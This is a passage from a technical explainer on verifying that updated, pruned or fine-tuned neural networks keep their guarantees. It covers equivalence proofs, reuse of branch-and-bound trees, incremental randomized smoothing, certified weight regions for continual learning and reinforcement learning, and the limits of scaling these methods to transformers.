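Most classifiers turn their scores into confidences with the softmax function. For scores z₁, …, zₙ, the confidence in class i is e^zᵢ divided by the sum of e^zⱼ over all classes, so the confidences add up to 1. If the top class has confidence 0.9, its exponential is nine times the sum of the others, and therefore at least nine times any one of them. Its score is then at least ln 9, or about 2.20, above every other score. For confidence δ, the lead is at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

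By the margin argument, the class cannot change if every output moves by less than half of this lead. At a confidence of 0.9, half the lead is 1.10.

| Reference model's confidence | Smallest lead over any rival | Each output may move by less than |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.45 |
| 0.9999999 | 16.12 | 8.06 |

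δ-Top-1 equivalence requires the top class to have a clear lead in the reference model, but only to rank first in the updated model. This difference leaves a margin, so a proof of ε-equivalence on the scores also proves δ-Top-1 equivalence when δ is high enough. With ε = 1, the top class stays the same wherever its lead in the reference model is at least 2, which covers every input with a confidence of about 0.88 or more.

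VeryDiff checks each pair of classes k and j separately, so it doesn't need one bound that holds for every output. For each pair, it solves a linear program that maximizes the updated model's score for j minus its score for k. The program covers only cases where the reference model puts k ahead by the required lead and where the two models' outputs differ by an amount that the differential zonotope allows. If j's score never exceeds k's for any pair, the proof is complete.

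The lead determines confidence exactly only when there are two classes. With five classes, the top score could lead each of the other four by exactly ln 9, and its confidence would be 9/(9 + 4), or about 0.69. With a threshold of 0.9, VeryDiff may therefore also check inputs whose confidence is well below 0.9. With a threshold of 0.99, the lowest confidence it could include for five classes is about 0.96. Its proofs remain valid, but it can raise false alarms on inputs that the requirement doesn't cover.

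### The particle-jet networks

Teuber and colleagues tested the new definition on networks that sort particle jets, the narrow sprays produced by collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, into five classes. Small networks are valuable here because the classifier could run in the detector's first filter, custom hardware that has to discard most of the data in real time. The researchers trained four networks with two or four hidden layers, pruned 10 to 50 per cent of the neurons, and trained them a little further, producing 40 updated models. They checked each model over five input regions, extending from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations, and at eight confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9999999.

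Of the 1,600 resulting queries, 1,427 had real counterexamples. The updates had broken 17 of the 40 models, cutting their accuracy from about 75 per cent to below 57. But those models account for only 680 queries, so at least 747 of the counterexamples came from models whose accuracy was within about a point of the original. Some counterexamples may be combinations of measurements that no actual collision would produce, since the region is a box that includes every combination within its limits.

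VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 of the remaining 173 queries, and α,β-CROWN in 18. On the queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff's median speedup was about 324-fold. That median comes from at most 18 queries, and Teuber and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on a single processor thread with an extra layer to express the requirement. Still, VeryDiff gave a guarantee at an equal or lower threshold for each of the ten updated models on which α,β-CROWN succeeded at all.

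Tracking the difference explains little of the gap between 77 and 18, because VeryDiff still proved 73 queries with its differential zonotope switched off. Seventy queries were proved both ways, seven only with the differential zonotope, and three only without it. The differential zonotope helped mainly with speed and at the more useful thresholds. For one network with 10 per cent of its neurons pruned, VeryDiff proved equivalence at a threshold of 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without the differential zonotope, it ran out of time after ten minutes, having made four times as many splits and covered only 19 per cent of the region.

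The speedups shrank as the threshold approached 1, because fewer inputs meet a higher threshold and analyzing the two networks separately can often handle those that do. At 0.5 the required lead is zero, so the difficulty with Top-1 equivalence returns. Teuber and colleagues conjecture that the benefit is greatest at a threshold above 0.5 and at or below 0.9.

For a second set of networks, which distinguish two varieties of rice, the benefit of tracking the difference depended on how similar the two networks' weights were. When the absolute differences between the weights added up to less than 20, the median speedups were more than 100-fold. The benefit declined as that total grew, and it was smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two.

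### What if the reference model's confidence is wrong?

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence are correct. Even if the reference model is poorly calibrated, a δ-Top-1 proof still guarantees that the two models agree wherever the reference model's confidence reaches δ, but those may not be the inputs that matter.

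In the apple example, the lead never exceeds 1, so the reference model's confidence never exceeds about 0.73. At a threshold of 0.9, the requirement would apply to no inputs, and every update would pass, even one that swaps the two classes. Multiplying both of the reference model's scores by 10 leaves its answers unchanged, but its confidence then reaches 0.9 whenever x is above 0.61 or below 0.39, so the requirement applies to 78 per cent of the range. A proof at a threshold of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many realistic inputs reach that confidence.

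An overconfident reference model causes the opposite problem. The requirement applies to more inputs, including more of the model's confident mistakes, and an update that corrects one of those mistakes violates it. Teuber and colleagues treat the reference model's confidence as trustworthy and suggest training for better calibration where it isn't. But better calibration would leave fewer inputs covered by the requirement. A well-calibrated model that is right 75 per cent of the time must have an average confidence of 0.75. With five classes, its confidence can't fall below 0.2, so it must be below the 0.9 threshold on at least a fifth of ordinary inputs, where the proof permits any change.

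Athavale and colleagues, who study pairs of inputs to one network, question whether every confident answer needs this protection. They propose a symmetric condition, which counts a disagreement only if both answers are confident. If one score is x and the other is always 0, an input of 1.1 gives one class with confidence 0.75, and an input of −0.4 gives the other with confidence 0.6. If only the first answer counts as confident, the original condition treats this as a failure, while the symmetric one allows it. Allowing it makes sense if people review the uncertain answers. With the symmetric condition, their tool could prove robustness for a particle-jet network at a threshold of 0.8, where it had timed out with the original condition.

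Applied to updates, either condition would depend on the reference model's confidence, which an operator can no longer see after replacing that model. The updated model's confidence is no substitute. A proof at a threshold of 0.9 still allows the updated model to choose a new class with confidence 0.95 on an input where the reference model had only 0.6. To know whether the proof covers a particular answer, the operator has to run the reference model as well, which defeats the purpose of pruning it.

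## Can the proof for the old version be reused for the new one?

Incremental verification checks the updated model against the original specification and uses the reference model's proof only to save time. It doesn't require the two networks to be equivalent, which would be the wrong requirement for an update that is supposed to change some answers. A successful proof therefore doesn't show how close the two networks are. If the specification requires an output of at least −14, an update that moves the output from 10 to 1,000 passes.

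### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. They write the specification as a quantity that must not fall below zero, such as the output plus 14. The bounding step computes a lower bound on that quantity over the whole input region, using approximations for the ReLUs. If the bound is zero or more, the proof is finished. If it is negative, the verifier checks for a real counterexample. If it finds none, it branches by splitting the problem in two and bounding each part separately.

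Halving the range of one input at a time, as ReluDiff does, works badly for images with thousands of pixels. Verifiers for image networks usually split on an unstable neuron instead, taking its on and off cases separately. Once the verifier has split on every unstable neuron, no approximation is left, and the search must end. The order of the splits strongly affects how long the search takes, but the scoring rule the verifier uses to choose the next neuron is often wrong.

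The splits form a tree. The root is the whole problem, each internal node is a subproblem the verifier had to split, and each leaf of a finished proof is a subproblem it proved. Together the leaves cover every case. A tree with five leaves has four internal nodes, so a proof of that size takes nine bounding calls, four of which fail.

### Reusing, reordering and pruning the tree

Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, saves this tree. The tree records only which neurons the verifier split and in what order, so it fits any network with the same architecture, whatever its weights. In their example, the two networks have two inputs between 0 and 1 and four ReLU neurons, and the output must be at least −14. For the original network, the first lower bound on the output plus 14 is −7, which is too low to prove the property, so the verifier splits on neuron 1 and continues until the tree has nine nodes.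 Verifying the updated network from scratch produces the same tree and takes another nine calls.

The simplest way to save verifier calls is to skip the four subproblems that were too hard to settle in one step for the reference model, since they will probably be too hard for a similar network too. IVAN can start directly at the five old leaves. In the example, the verifier proves all five for the updated model, so the proof takes five calls.

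The old tree also shows which splits helped. IVAN scores a split by how much it raised the lower bound in the part that improved less. If a bound of −7 became −6.9 in one part and −3 in the other, the score would be 0.1. IVAN averages these scores for each neuron and combines them with the verifier's usual rule:

new score = α × usual score + (1 − α) × (observed score − θ).

α sets how much to trust the usual rule, and θ is the improvement a split must exceed for the result to count in its favour. In the example, neuron 1 was a poor first choice. Starting again from the root and splitting on neuron 4 first gives a tree of only five nodes, which also takes five calls.

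Combining the two ideas is awkward because starting at the old leaves also keeps the old order of splits. IVAN therefore edits the tree by deleting the poor split on neuron 1, discarding one of the two branches beneath it, and attaching the other to the root. It keeps the branch whose lower bound was closer to the root's, since that branch's later splits are more likely to suit the undivided problem. Three leaves remain, and the verifier proves each in one call.

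| Method | Bounding calls | New splits |
|---|---:|---:|
| From scratch | 9 | 4 |
| Reuse the old leaves | 5 | 0 |
| Reorder and start again | 5 | 2 |
| Full method, with pruning | 3 | 0 |

IVAN can safely discard half of a proof because it does not carry over any of the old conclusions. It bounds every leaf again with the updated weights, and the leaves of the edited tree still cover every case. If a leaf fails, the verifier splits it further. A poorly chosen tree can make verification slower, but the method still produces no false proofs and remains complete.

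### How large a change does the tree survive?

Ugare and colleagues prove a limit for updates that change only the last layer. Let b be the lower bound that the tree gave for the reference model, and let η be the greatest possible length of the list of values entering the last layer, measured as a vector. The vector C picks out the specified quantity from the outputs. The matrix E holds the weight changes, and its size ‖E‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The same tree gives the same verdict for the updated model if

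‖E‖ ≤ |b| / (‖C‖ × η).

By the same margin argument, the update shifts the outputs by at most ‖E‖ × η, and therefore the specified quantity by at most ‖C‖ × ‖E‖ × η. If b is 0.5, ‖C‖ is 1 and η is 10, the tree remains valid as long as ‖E‖ is at most 0.05. In a last layer with 100 weights, every weight could change by 0.005.

The limit also applies when b is negative. If the change is within it, a tree that was too small to prove the property for the reference model is also too small for the updated one. If the change is small enough for every partial tree, a fresh run with the same splitting rule has to rebuild the whole old tree. Plain reuse then skips exactly the internal nodes, so a tree with L leaves takes L calls instead of 2L − 1. If all calls take equally long, the speedup is 2 − 1/L, which is always below two.

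When b is positive and the update is within the limit, the inequality already implies that the updated model meets the specification, so nobody needs to run the verifier. The tree is more useful beyond the limit, where the theorem gives no guarantee. Some old leaves may then fail and need more splits, or the old splits may be the wrong ones. Ugare and colleagues leave to future work a limit for the full method and for changes to earlier layers.

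### What IVAN saved in practice

The main experiments tested IVAN on image classifiers and ACAS Xu networks whose weights had been rounded to 16-bit and 8-bit integers. The networks had between 300 and 9,508 neurons. The specification for the image classifiers was that small pixel changes must not alter the answer. IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as the same kind of verifier starting from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu. Both figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few extreme cases.

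The largest speedup, 43 times, came from one MNIST problem, where pruning cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Most problems gained little. On the same quantised network, 83 problems had speedups below 1.2, but these were easy, and IVAN needed about 16 seconds in total for all of them. A few harder problems that had timed out when verified from scratch finished within the time limit.

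Reordering splits based on what was learned from the old proof was faster than only reusing the old tree in nine of ten combinations of image network and rounding. In one case, only reusing the tree slowed verification to 0.75 times the original speed. The full method ran at 1.25 to 4.43 times the original speed, and its speedup was larger for 16-bit rounding, the smaller update, on all five networks.

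Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 2, 5 or 10 per cent to find when reusing the proof stops saving time. At 2 per cent, IVAN still sped up verification of all five image networks, by 1.3 to 2 times. At 5 per cent, one network took nearly twice as long as it would have from scratch, one was sped up by 1.57 times, and the other three gained little. At 10 per cent, IVAN was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five. The researchers argue that even the 2 per cent change disturbs a network more than quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning usually does. They may be right, but they did not test any fine-tuned networks.

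A two- to fourfold speedup is useful, but it doesn't change which networks are small enough to verify. Switching to a better verifier can help more, as the VeryDiff comparisons showed. IVAN works on top of any branch-and-bound verifier, so a team can also combine it with a better one.

### Finding a broken update quickly

The order in which the verifier visits the leaves makes no difference to the total work of a proof, which has to cover every leaf. But order matters a great deal when the update has broken the specification, because the verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample.

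*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses a simple version of this idea. If the reference model had a counterexample, the solver first searches the updated model for a counterexample that has the same on-off pattern of neurons. In the paper's worked example, it finds one after a single step of its linear solver. If that search fails, the solver next checks the subproblems that the old run left unsolved, and checks those with an old proof last. It can reuse parts of those proofs, and how much this helps depends on the size of the update.

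*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further in a tool called Olive. Counterexample potentiality is an estimate of how likely a subproblem is to contain a violation. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), Olive uses its ordering mainly to infer which nodes of the old tree it needs to visit.

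*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) defines a score of this kind for verification from scratch. A subproblem scores minus infinity if its lower bound is positive, because it then can't contain a counterexample, and plus infinity if a counterexample has been confirmed in it. The rest score between 0 and 1, depending on their depth in the tree and how far their lower bound falls below zero.

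Zhang and colleagues report that Olive clearly outperforms earlier methods on problems that contain counterexamples and performs about as well as IVAN where the property holds. A better search order should produce this pattern. It also helps in practice, since a developer who has just broken a safety property needs to know quickly.

### Networks that change while in use

Some networks adapt so often that even a fast proof takes too long. Wei and Liu studied a network that predicts a person's movements for a robot and keeps learning as it runs. Their first way to save time, which resembles IVAN's plain reuse, is to keep the old division of the input region and recompute only the output range of each piece.

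Wei and Liu's second method applies the perturbation tolerance described earlier by replacing each weight with an interval. A weight of 2 might become the interval from 1.9 to 2.1. If the output range of this interval network meets the specification, so does every ordinary network whose weights lie inside the intervals. But the intervals make the bounds looser. With an input between 0 and 3, a weight of exactly 2 contributes between 0 and 6, while the interval contributes between 0 and 6.3. Wei and Liu set the width to five times the largest change they expected in one step. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead optimise the intervals to contain future updates.

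The movement network had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. One check from scratch took 11.6 seconds. Keeping the input pieces reduced this to 3.9 seconds, and adding weight intervals reduced the average to 0.43 seconds. When only the last layer changed, the verifier could also store the ranges computed for the earlier layers, and the average fell from 11.4 seconds to 0.12 seconds. The paper's headline speedup of up to 100 times comes from this last-layer case.

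That number is not comparable with IVAN's. Wei and Liu's verifier is incomplete, and even when run from scratch it proved the specification on only about 94 per cent of the input region. The shortcuts lowered that share by less than one percentage point. The updates were also tiny. No weight changed by more than about 0.0005 per step, and the speedup shrank when the weights changed faster.

FANC, a 2022 tool, transfers proofs from a network to several approximate versions of it, such as quantised or pruned copies. It uses proof templates, sets of values at an intermediate layer that capture part of the original proof. If a template also holds for the approximate network, the verifier can stop once it shows that all the inputs lead into the template. Ugare and colleagues, whose group also built FANC, describe it as limited to incomplete verifiers and to certain kinds of input change, such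 as rotations and altered patches of an image. They developed IVAN to try to remove those limits.

### Randomized smoothing

All these verifiers must reason about individual neurons, which limits them to small networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this by running the network on many noisy copies of an input and counting how often it predicts each class. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the network is most likely to predict under the noise.

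Suppose that class has a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half, and that the noise has standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and p = 0.80, the radius is 0.84. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower bound from random samples.

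The guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, but it holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99 per cent. It also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so an operator who relies on it must run the network many times for each answer.

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reuses the old estimate after an update. The method estimates an upper bound ζ on the probability that the reference model and the updated model disagree on a noisy copy of the input. If the reference model chooses a class with probability at least p, the updated model must choose it with probability at least p − ζ, so the new certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p − ζ). With p = 0.80 and ζ = 0.01, the radius falls only from 0.84σ to 0.81σ.

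This saves samples because a probability near zero is easier to estimate than one near one half. The typical error of an estimate from n samples is √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the true probability, so the error is largest when q is 0.5. Ugare and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability of 0.5 to within half a percentage point at 99 per cent confidence takes 216,900 samples, while estimating one of 0.05 takes 41,500. Disagreement after an update was rarer still, with average values of ζ between 0.006 and 0.010 for 8-bit quantisation and for pruning the smallest 10 per cent of weights.

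The method also stores the random seeds and the reference model's answers from the first certification. It can then recreate the same noise and run only the updated model, which halves the work of estimating ζ. When p is already close to 1, estimating a different small probability has no advantage, so the method certifies the updated model in the ordinary way.

The highest speedup was 4.1 times, in experiments that included ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, thousands of times more than the ACAS Xu networks have. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the old and new estimates can each be wrong and their error probabilities add up. Two bounds at 99 per cent confidence give a combined result at 98 per cent. Subtracting ζ also means that the new radius can't exceed the old one, so this method can't show that an update made the model more robust.

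### Learned conflicts do not cross an update

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save a different part of the old search, its conflicts. A conflict is a combination of on-off settings for neurons that the verifier has ruled out. For example, it may have shown that no input in the region can violate the specification while neuron 1 is on and neuron 3 is off. When a later search reaches that combination and the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier can discard the subproblem instead of splitting it further. A separate logic solver stores the conflicts and works out what they imply for the remaining neurons.

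Elsaleh and colleagues' method does not reuse conflicts after the weights change, despite the word "incremental" in the paper's title. They prove that reuse is sound when the new question concerns the same network and is at least as restrictive as the old one. If a violation is impossible within an input region, it is also impossible within any smaller region inside it. Changing the weights breaks this argument, because inputs that were safe under a given on-off pattern may now violate the specification.

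Reusing conflicts on one network gave moderate savings. One task was to find the largest region around an image in which the classifier's answer stays the same, which takes a series of proofs over regions of different sizes. Reuse cut the average time from 316 seconds to 234, a speedup of 1.35 times, and raised the number of cases solved from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. In a spacecraft-docking problem that required repeated splitting of the input region, the speedup was 1.92 times.

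IVAN can reuse the old tree after an update because it uses the tree only to choose where to split, and then checks every leaf on the new network. A conflict, by contrast, is a claim about what the network can do, and the verifier relies on that claim to skip work. To reuse a conflict after an update, the verifier would first have to prove that it still holds for the new weights.

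## Can a set of safe updates be proved in advance?

Most of the methods described so far check an update after it has been made. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead certify a region of weights in advance, and later updates must stay within it. They cite guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that lets medical device makers plan model updates in advance if they can show beforehand that the updates are safe.

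As long as someone enforces the region's limits, the certificate holds whatever data or training algorithm produced the update. It therefore holds even when a model's owner chooses updates strategically. *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies this possibility for audits of properties such as group fairness. By contrast, the guarantees against forgetting in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) depend on the training method.

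### What the region guarantees

The specification here is a limit on an average. Let φ(θ, x, y) measure how badly a model with weights θ does on an input x whose correct answer is y. In the experiments, φ is essentially 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. A locally invariant domain is a connected region T of weight settings that contains the reference model's weights and satisfies

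E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

where E is the average over all the inputs that the task can produce. With δ = 0.1, every model in the region is right at least 90 per cent of the time.

This proof covers infinitely many updated models, while most of the proofs in earlier sections cover only one. But those proofs cover every input in a region, and this one covers only average performance on one kind of input, so it can hold even if an update adds a serious failure on rare inputs.

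A region that contains only the reference model's weights is valid if that model meets the limit, but it permits no updates. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for a large valid region. Finding the largest one is intractable if it can have any shape, so they search among simple shapes, mainly boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper bound.

### Computing a box

To check a candidate box, the method replaces each weight with its interval, as Wei and Liu do, and runs one fixed example at a time through the network, which gives a range for each class score. The example passes only if the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class. Every model in the box then classifies that example correctly. The share of examples that pass is therefore a lower bound on each model's accuracy on the tested examples. The check takes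 at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

For example, suppose a classifier has a single weight w, currently 2, and answers "apple" when wx is above 1 and "pear" otherwise. It correctly classifies three apples, at x = 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and two pears, at x = 0.4 and 0.2. If w can range from 1.55 to 2.45, the apple at 0.6 could score as little as 0.93, so it fails the check. The other four examples pass, so every weight in this box is certified to give at least 80 per cent accuracy on the five examples. If fine-tuning proposes w = 1.1, which would misclassify two apples, the method moves w back to the nearest limit, 1.55. The method can repeat this step, called projection, after every training step so that training continues from a permitted weight.

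A real network has too many weights to choose the limits by hand. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a large box by maximising

size of the box + λ × (δ − upper bound on the average φ).

The number λ sets the penalty for breaking the limit. The search alternates between adjusting the box to increase this total and adjusting λ, which rises while the bound exceeds δ and falls while the bound is below it. This is called a primal-dual method because it adjusts the solution and the penalty together. Accuracy can't guide the search because it changes in jumps, so the search uses the model's average confidence in the right class instead. The search may end on a box that slightly breaks the limit, so the guarantee rests on a final certificate computed from the real accuracy.

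A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In the example above, letting w range from 1.7 to 4.9 also certifies 80 per cent, and the range is more than three times as wide, but it excludes 1.6, which a new task might need. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw the same problem in practice. Their search kept finding larger boxes, but the ones that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early. Later growth seemed to be mostly in weights with little effect on the output. They therefore stop the search early and save several boxes along the way. When a new task arrives, they can use the box closest to the proposed weights or the one that gives the best result on the new data.

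When a model learns several tasks in sequence, the method computes a box after each one and keeps only the overlap. If one task allows a weight between 1.55 and 2.45 and the next allows it between 2.1 and 3, later updates must keep it between 2.1 and 2.45. The overlap is easy to compute, but it can only stay the same or shrink with each task. A team that has stored examples from the old tasks can instead compute a new box around the current model that meets all the requirements.

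### The cost of a finite sample

The specification concerns every input that the task can produce, but the certificate counts passes on a limited number of examples. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error this introduces. For a score between 0 and 1 and N independent examples, the true average exceeds the measured one by at most

√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

with probability at least 1 − β. For 99 per cent confidence, β is 0.01 and ln(1/β) is about 4.61. With 1,000 examples, the correction is √(4.61/2,000), or 0.048.

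| Examples | Correction at 99% confidence, in percentage points |
|---:|---:|
| 200 | 10.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 |

If 92 per cent of 1,000 examples pass the worst-case check, every model in the box has a true accuracy of at least 87.2 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. This bound comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to the pass rate, since each example either passes or fails once the box is fixed. The 4.8-point margin does not depend on how many models the box contains, because the check covers all weights in the box, including any chosen later. If five tasks are each certified at 99 per cent confidence, all five guarantees hold together with at least 95 per cent confidence.

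The calculation is valid only if the box is fixed before anyone draws the examples. If the search adjusts the box until enough of those examples pass, the pass rate partly reflects how well the box fits that sample. A box fitted to a single example could be enormous and still score 100 per cent. Even if the boxes are all fixed in advance, testing ten of them on the same 1,000 examples and keeping the best raises the correction from 4.8 to 5.9 points, because any of the ten might have scored well by luck. A team can avoid these problems by searching with one set of examples and certifying with another.

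Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for examples held out from training, but their published algorithm computes each box from the task's own training data. A certificate computed this way is valid for those examples, but Hoeffding's inequality does not extend it to new ones. The version that stores old examples draws only 200 per task when it recomputes a box. Even if the examples were held out, a sample of 200 would need a Hoeffding correction of 10.7 percentage points.

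### How much can the model still learn?

The first experiments used Split-MNIST, which divides MNIST's ten digits into five tasks, each with one odd and one even digit. A small network learned the tasks in order. It had two convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, and one ordinary layer. In the easiest version, the network was given the task each image came from. In another, it only had to classify the digit as odd or even. In the hardest, it had to identify the digit among all those seen so far. Over 100 runs, every continual-learning method did well on the easiest version, but accuracy fell on the other two as tasks accumulated. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that their method was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee.

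A separate test on the hardest version shows how much the box can restrict learning. With an ordinary box, the network reached only 20 per cent accuracy on the second task. Freezing the 5 per cent of weights that mattered most for the first task raised this to 39 per cent. Using some data from the second task to decide which weights needed room to change, and freezing the other 82.5 per cent, raised it to 73 per cent. These are averages over 15 runs that varied widely, but the difference is large. The certificate covers updates from any data, but in this test the box was much more useful when it was chosen with some knowledge of what the next update would need.

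The method also slows training. Learning two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. The search for the box accounted for 13 of the 27 extra seconds, and the rest of the procedure accounted for the other 14.

### Why early layers freeze

Interval bounds become looser as they pass through more layers. Suppose each neuron adds up 100 inputs, half with a weight of 0.1 and half with a weight of −0.1, and every ReLU is on. If each input may be off by 0.01, the bound on the error in the sum is 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, because interval arithmetic covers the case where all the errors push the sum in the same direction. A second such layer raises the bound to 1, and a third raises it to 10. To keep the final bound within 0.1, the values entering the third layer may be off by 0.01, but those entering the first may be off by only 0.0001.

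A small range for an early weight therefore uses up much more of the allowed error than the same range for a late one. The search assigns the widest ranges mostly to the last layers, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers of a deep network can become effectively frozen. This is a weakness of the bounds, since real errors partly cancel and many of the excluded changes may be harmless.

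If only the final linear layer can change, its inputs are fixed and the bounds for each example are exact. Each class score depends on its own weights, so a single weight setting can produce all of an example's worst-case scores. The bound on average accuracy can still be too pessimistic, because different examples may reach their worst cases at different weight settings.

The larger experiments restrict updates to the end of the network. For Split-CIFAR10, which divides CIFAR10's ten classes of photographs into five tasks, the researchers trained all of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on the first task and then updated only the last layer. The paper's appendix describes the updated part as a small multi-layer network, but the rest of ResNet18 stays fixed either way. The method was consistently more accurate than other methods at telling animals from other objects, although its guaranteed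 accuracy was below the accuracy the alternatives achieved. Identifying the exact class remained very hard for every method.

In the language-model experiments, the certificate covers only changes to the weights of a linear classifier. A frozen language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and the classifier assigns a label to that embedding. With an embedding of 1,000 numbers and two classes, the classifier has only about 2,000 weights.

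In the hate speech experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used embeddings from five models, including OpenAI's 3-large. They trained a classifier on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, certified a box for it, and updated it on each of five other datasets. In the second experiment, they trained a classifier to label English text as negative, neutral or positive and then updated it on other languages. Both experiments gave non-trivial guarantees for the original task. Accuracy on the new task was sometimes slightly lower than without the constraint, but often comparable to the accuracy with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that discourages changes to important weights but gives no guarantees.

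The hate-speech guarantees concern macro accuracy, which gives each class equal weight however many examples it has. This makes the Hoeffding correction larger when one class is rare. With 900 harmless and 100 hateful examples, the correction would be 8.0 points instead of 4.8.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present these results as the first empirical evidence that real language-model systems can have formal guarantees against forgetting or loss of alignment. The results support this claim for classifiers that use a language model's embeddings, but do not show that such guarantees are possible for the text a model writes or the requests it refuses.

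### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) had already used nested boxes of weights in a method called InterContiNet. The method first trains the network normally inside the previous task's box. It then takes the widest box around the new weights that fits inside the old one and shrinks it until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy.

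In one example, a network reached 95.3 per cent accuracy on its first task, classifying images of clothes. Setting the fraction of this accuracy to be kept at 95 per cent guaranteed at least 0.95 × 95.3, or about 90.5 per cent, through all later training. Setting it at 5 per cent lowered the guaranteed minimum to less than 5 per cent. The network still stayed above 90 per cent on the first task, so a weak guarantee does not mean that the model has forgotten much.

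On Split-MNIST, InterContiNet's average accuracy was 98.9 per cent when the network was told the task, 77.8 per cent when it had to tell odd digits from even ones, and 40.7 per cent when it had to identify the digit. EWC reached 97.0, 76.9 and 18.9 per cent. Training on all the tasks at once reached at least 98 per cent in every version, so both methods fell well short of it in the last two. On Split-CIFAR10, the researchers set the fraction at 10 per cent, so the guarantee could not exceed 10 per cent accuracy, whereas guessing between two classes gives 50 per cent.

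Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues improve on this approach by searching for a large box instead of accepting the first valid one, and by accounting for the finite sample. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply to the training set. In the newer paper's timing test, InterContiNet took 52 seconds to compute boxes, compared with 13 for the new method.

### Safe updates in reinforcement learning

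*SafeAdapt* applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. An engineer supplies a rule that labels unsafe actions, such as stepping towards an adjacent hole. The method lists every state with at least one unsafe action and certifies a box of weights, any of which makes the program choose a safe action in all those states. Because the list is complete, the guarantee needs no Hoeffding correction. The method works only if there are finitely many states and the program always takes the action it gives the highest probability.

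SafeAdapt uses the total probability of the safe actions to guide the search. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability is above M/(1 + M), the program will choose one of them, because at least one must have a probability above 1/(1 + M) while all the unsafe actions together have less. With two safe actions, the threshold is two thirds. A simple majority would not be enough. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23, for a total of 0.61, and the only unsafe action has 0.39, the program takes the unsafe action.

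The main test was Frozen Lake, a game in which the program must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. The program learned one layout and then adapted to another with holes in different places. The results below are averages over ten runs.

| Grid | Method | Dangerous states handled safely, old layout | Safe runs, old layout | Goal reached, old layout | Goal reached, new layout |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
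| 4 × 4 | No constraint | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| | EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | No constraint | 49% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | EWC | 79% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% | 88% |

On the small grid, the guarantee did not reduce success on the new layout. On the larger one, SafeAdapt reached the new goal less often than the other methods. The networks had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons on both grids, so a larger network might have done better on the larger grid.

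The benefit was smaller in a second game, Poisoned Apple, where the program had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. Without the constraint, the updated program chose unsafe actions in about 7 per cent of the old layout's dangerous states, but it never reached those states during its actual runs.

SafeAdapt guarantees safety only in the old environment. An adapted program will avoid every hole in the old lake, but it has to learn to avoid the new holes from the rewards alone.

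## How far do these proofs reach towards fine-tuned transformers?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a worst-case bound on the output difference between a whole transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and its fine-tuned version. Equivalence proofs cover much smaller networks. The guarantees available for large models cover a small set of weights, an average, or the results of a limited number of tests. Fine-tuned language models still look like good candidates for differential verification, because they have the same architecture as the reference model and usually similar weights.

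### The difference in scale

The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 weights each. Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model that is small by current standards, has 7.6 billion, nearly 600,000 times as many.

The proofs also become harder well before networks reach that size. ReluDiff failed on most cases for a digit classifier with 4,096 hidden neurons, even though both the update and the input region were tiny. Teuber and colleagues tried larger updates and regions on their particle-jet classifiers, which had at most four hidden layers.

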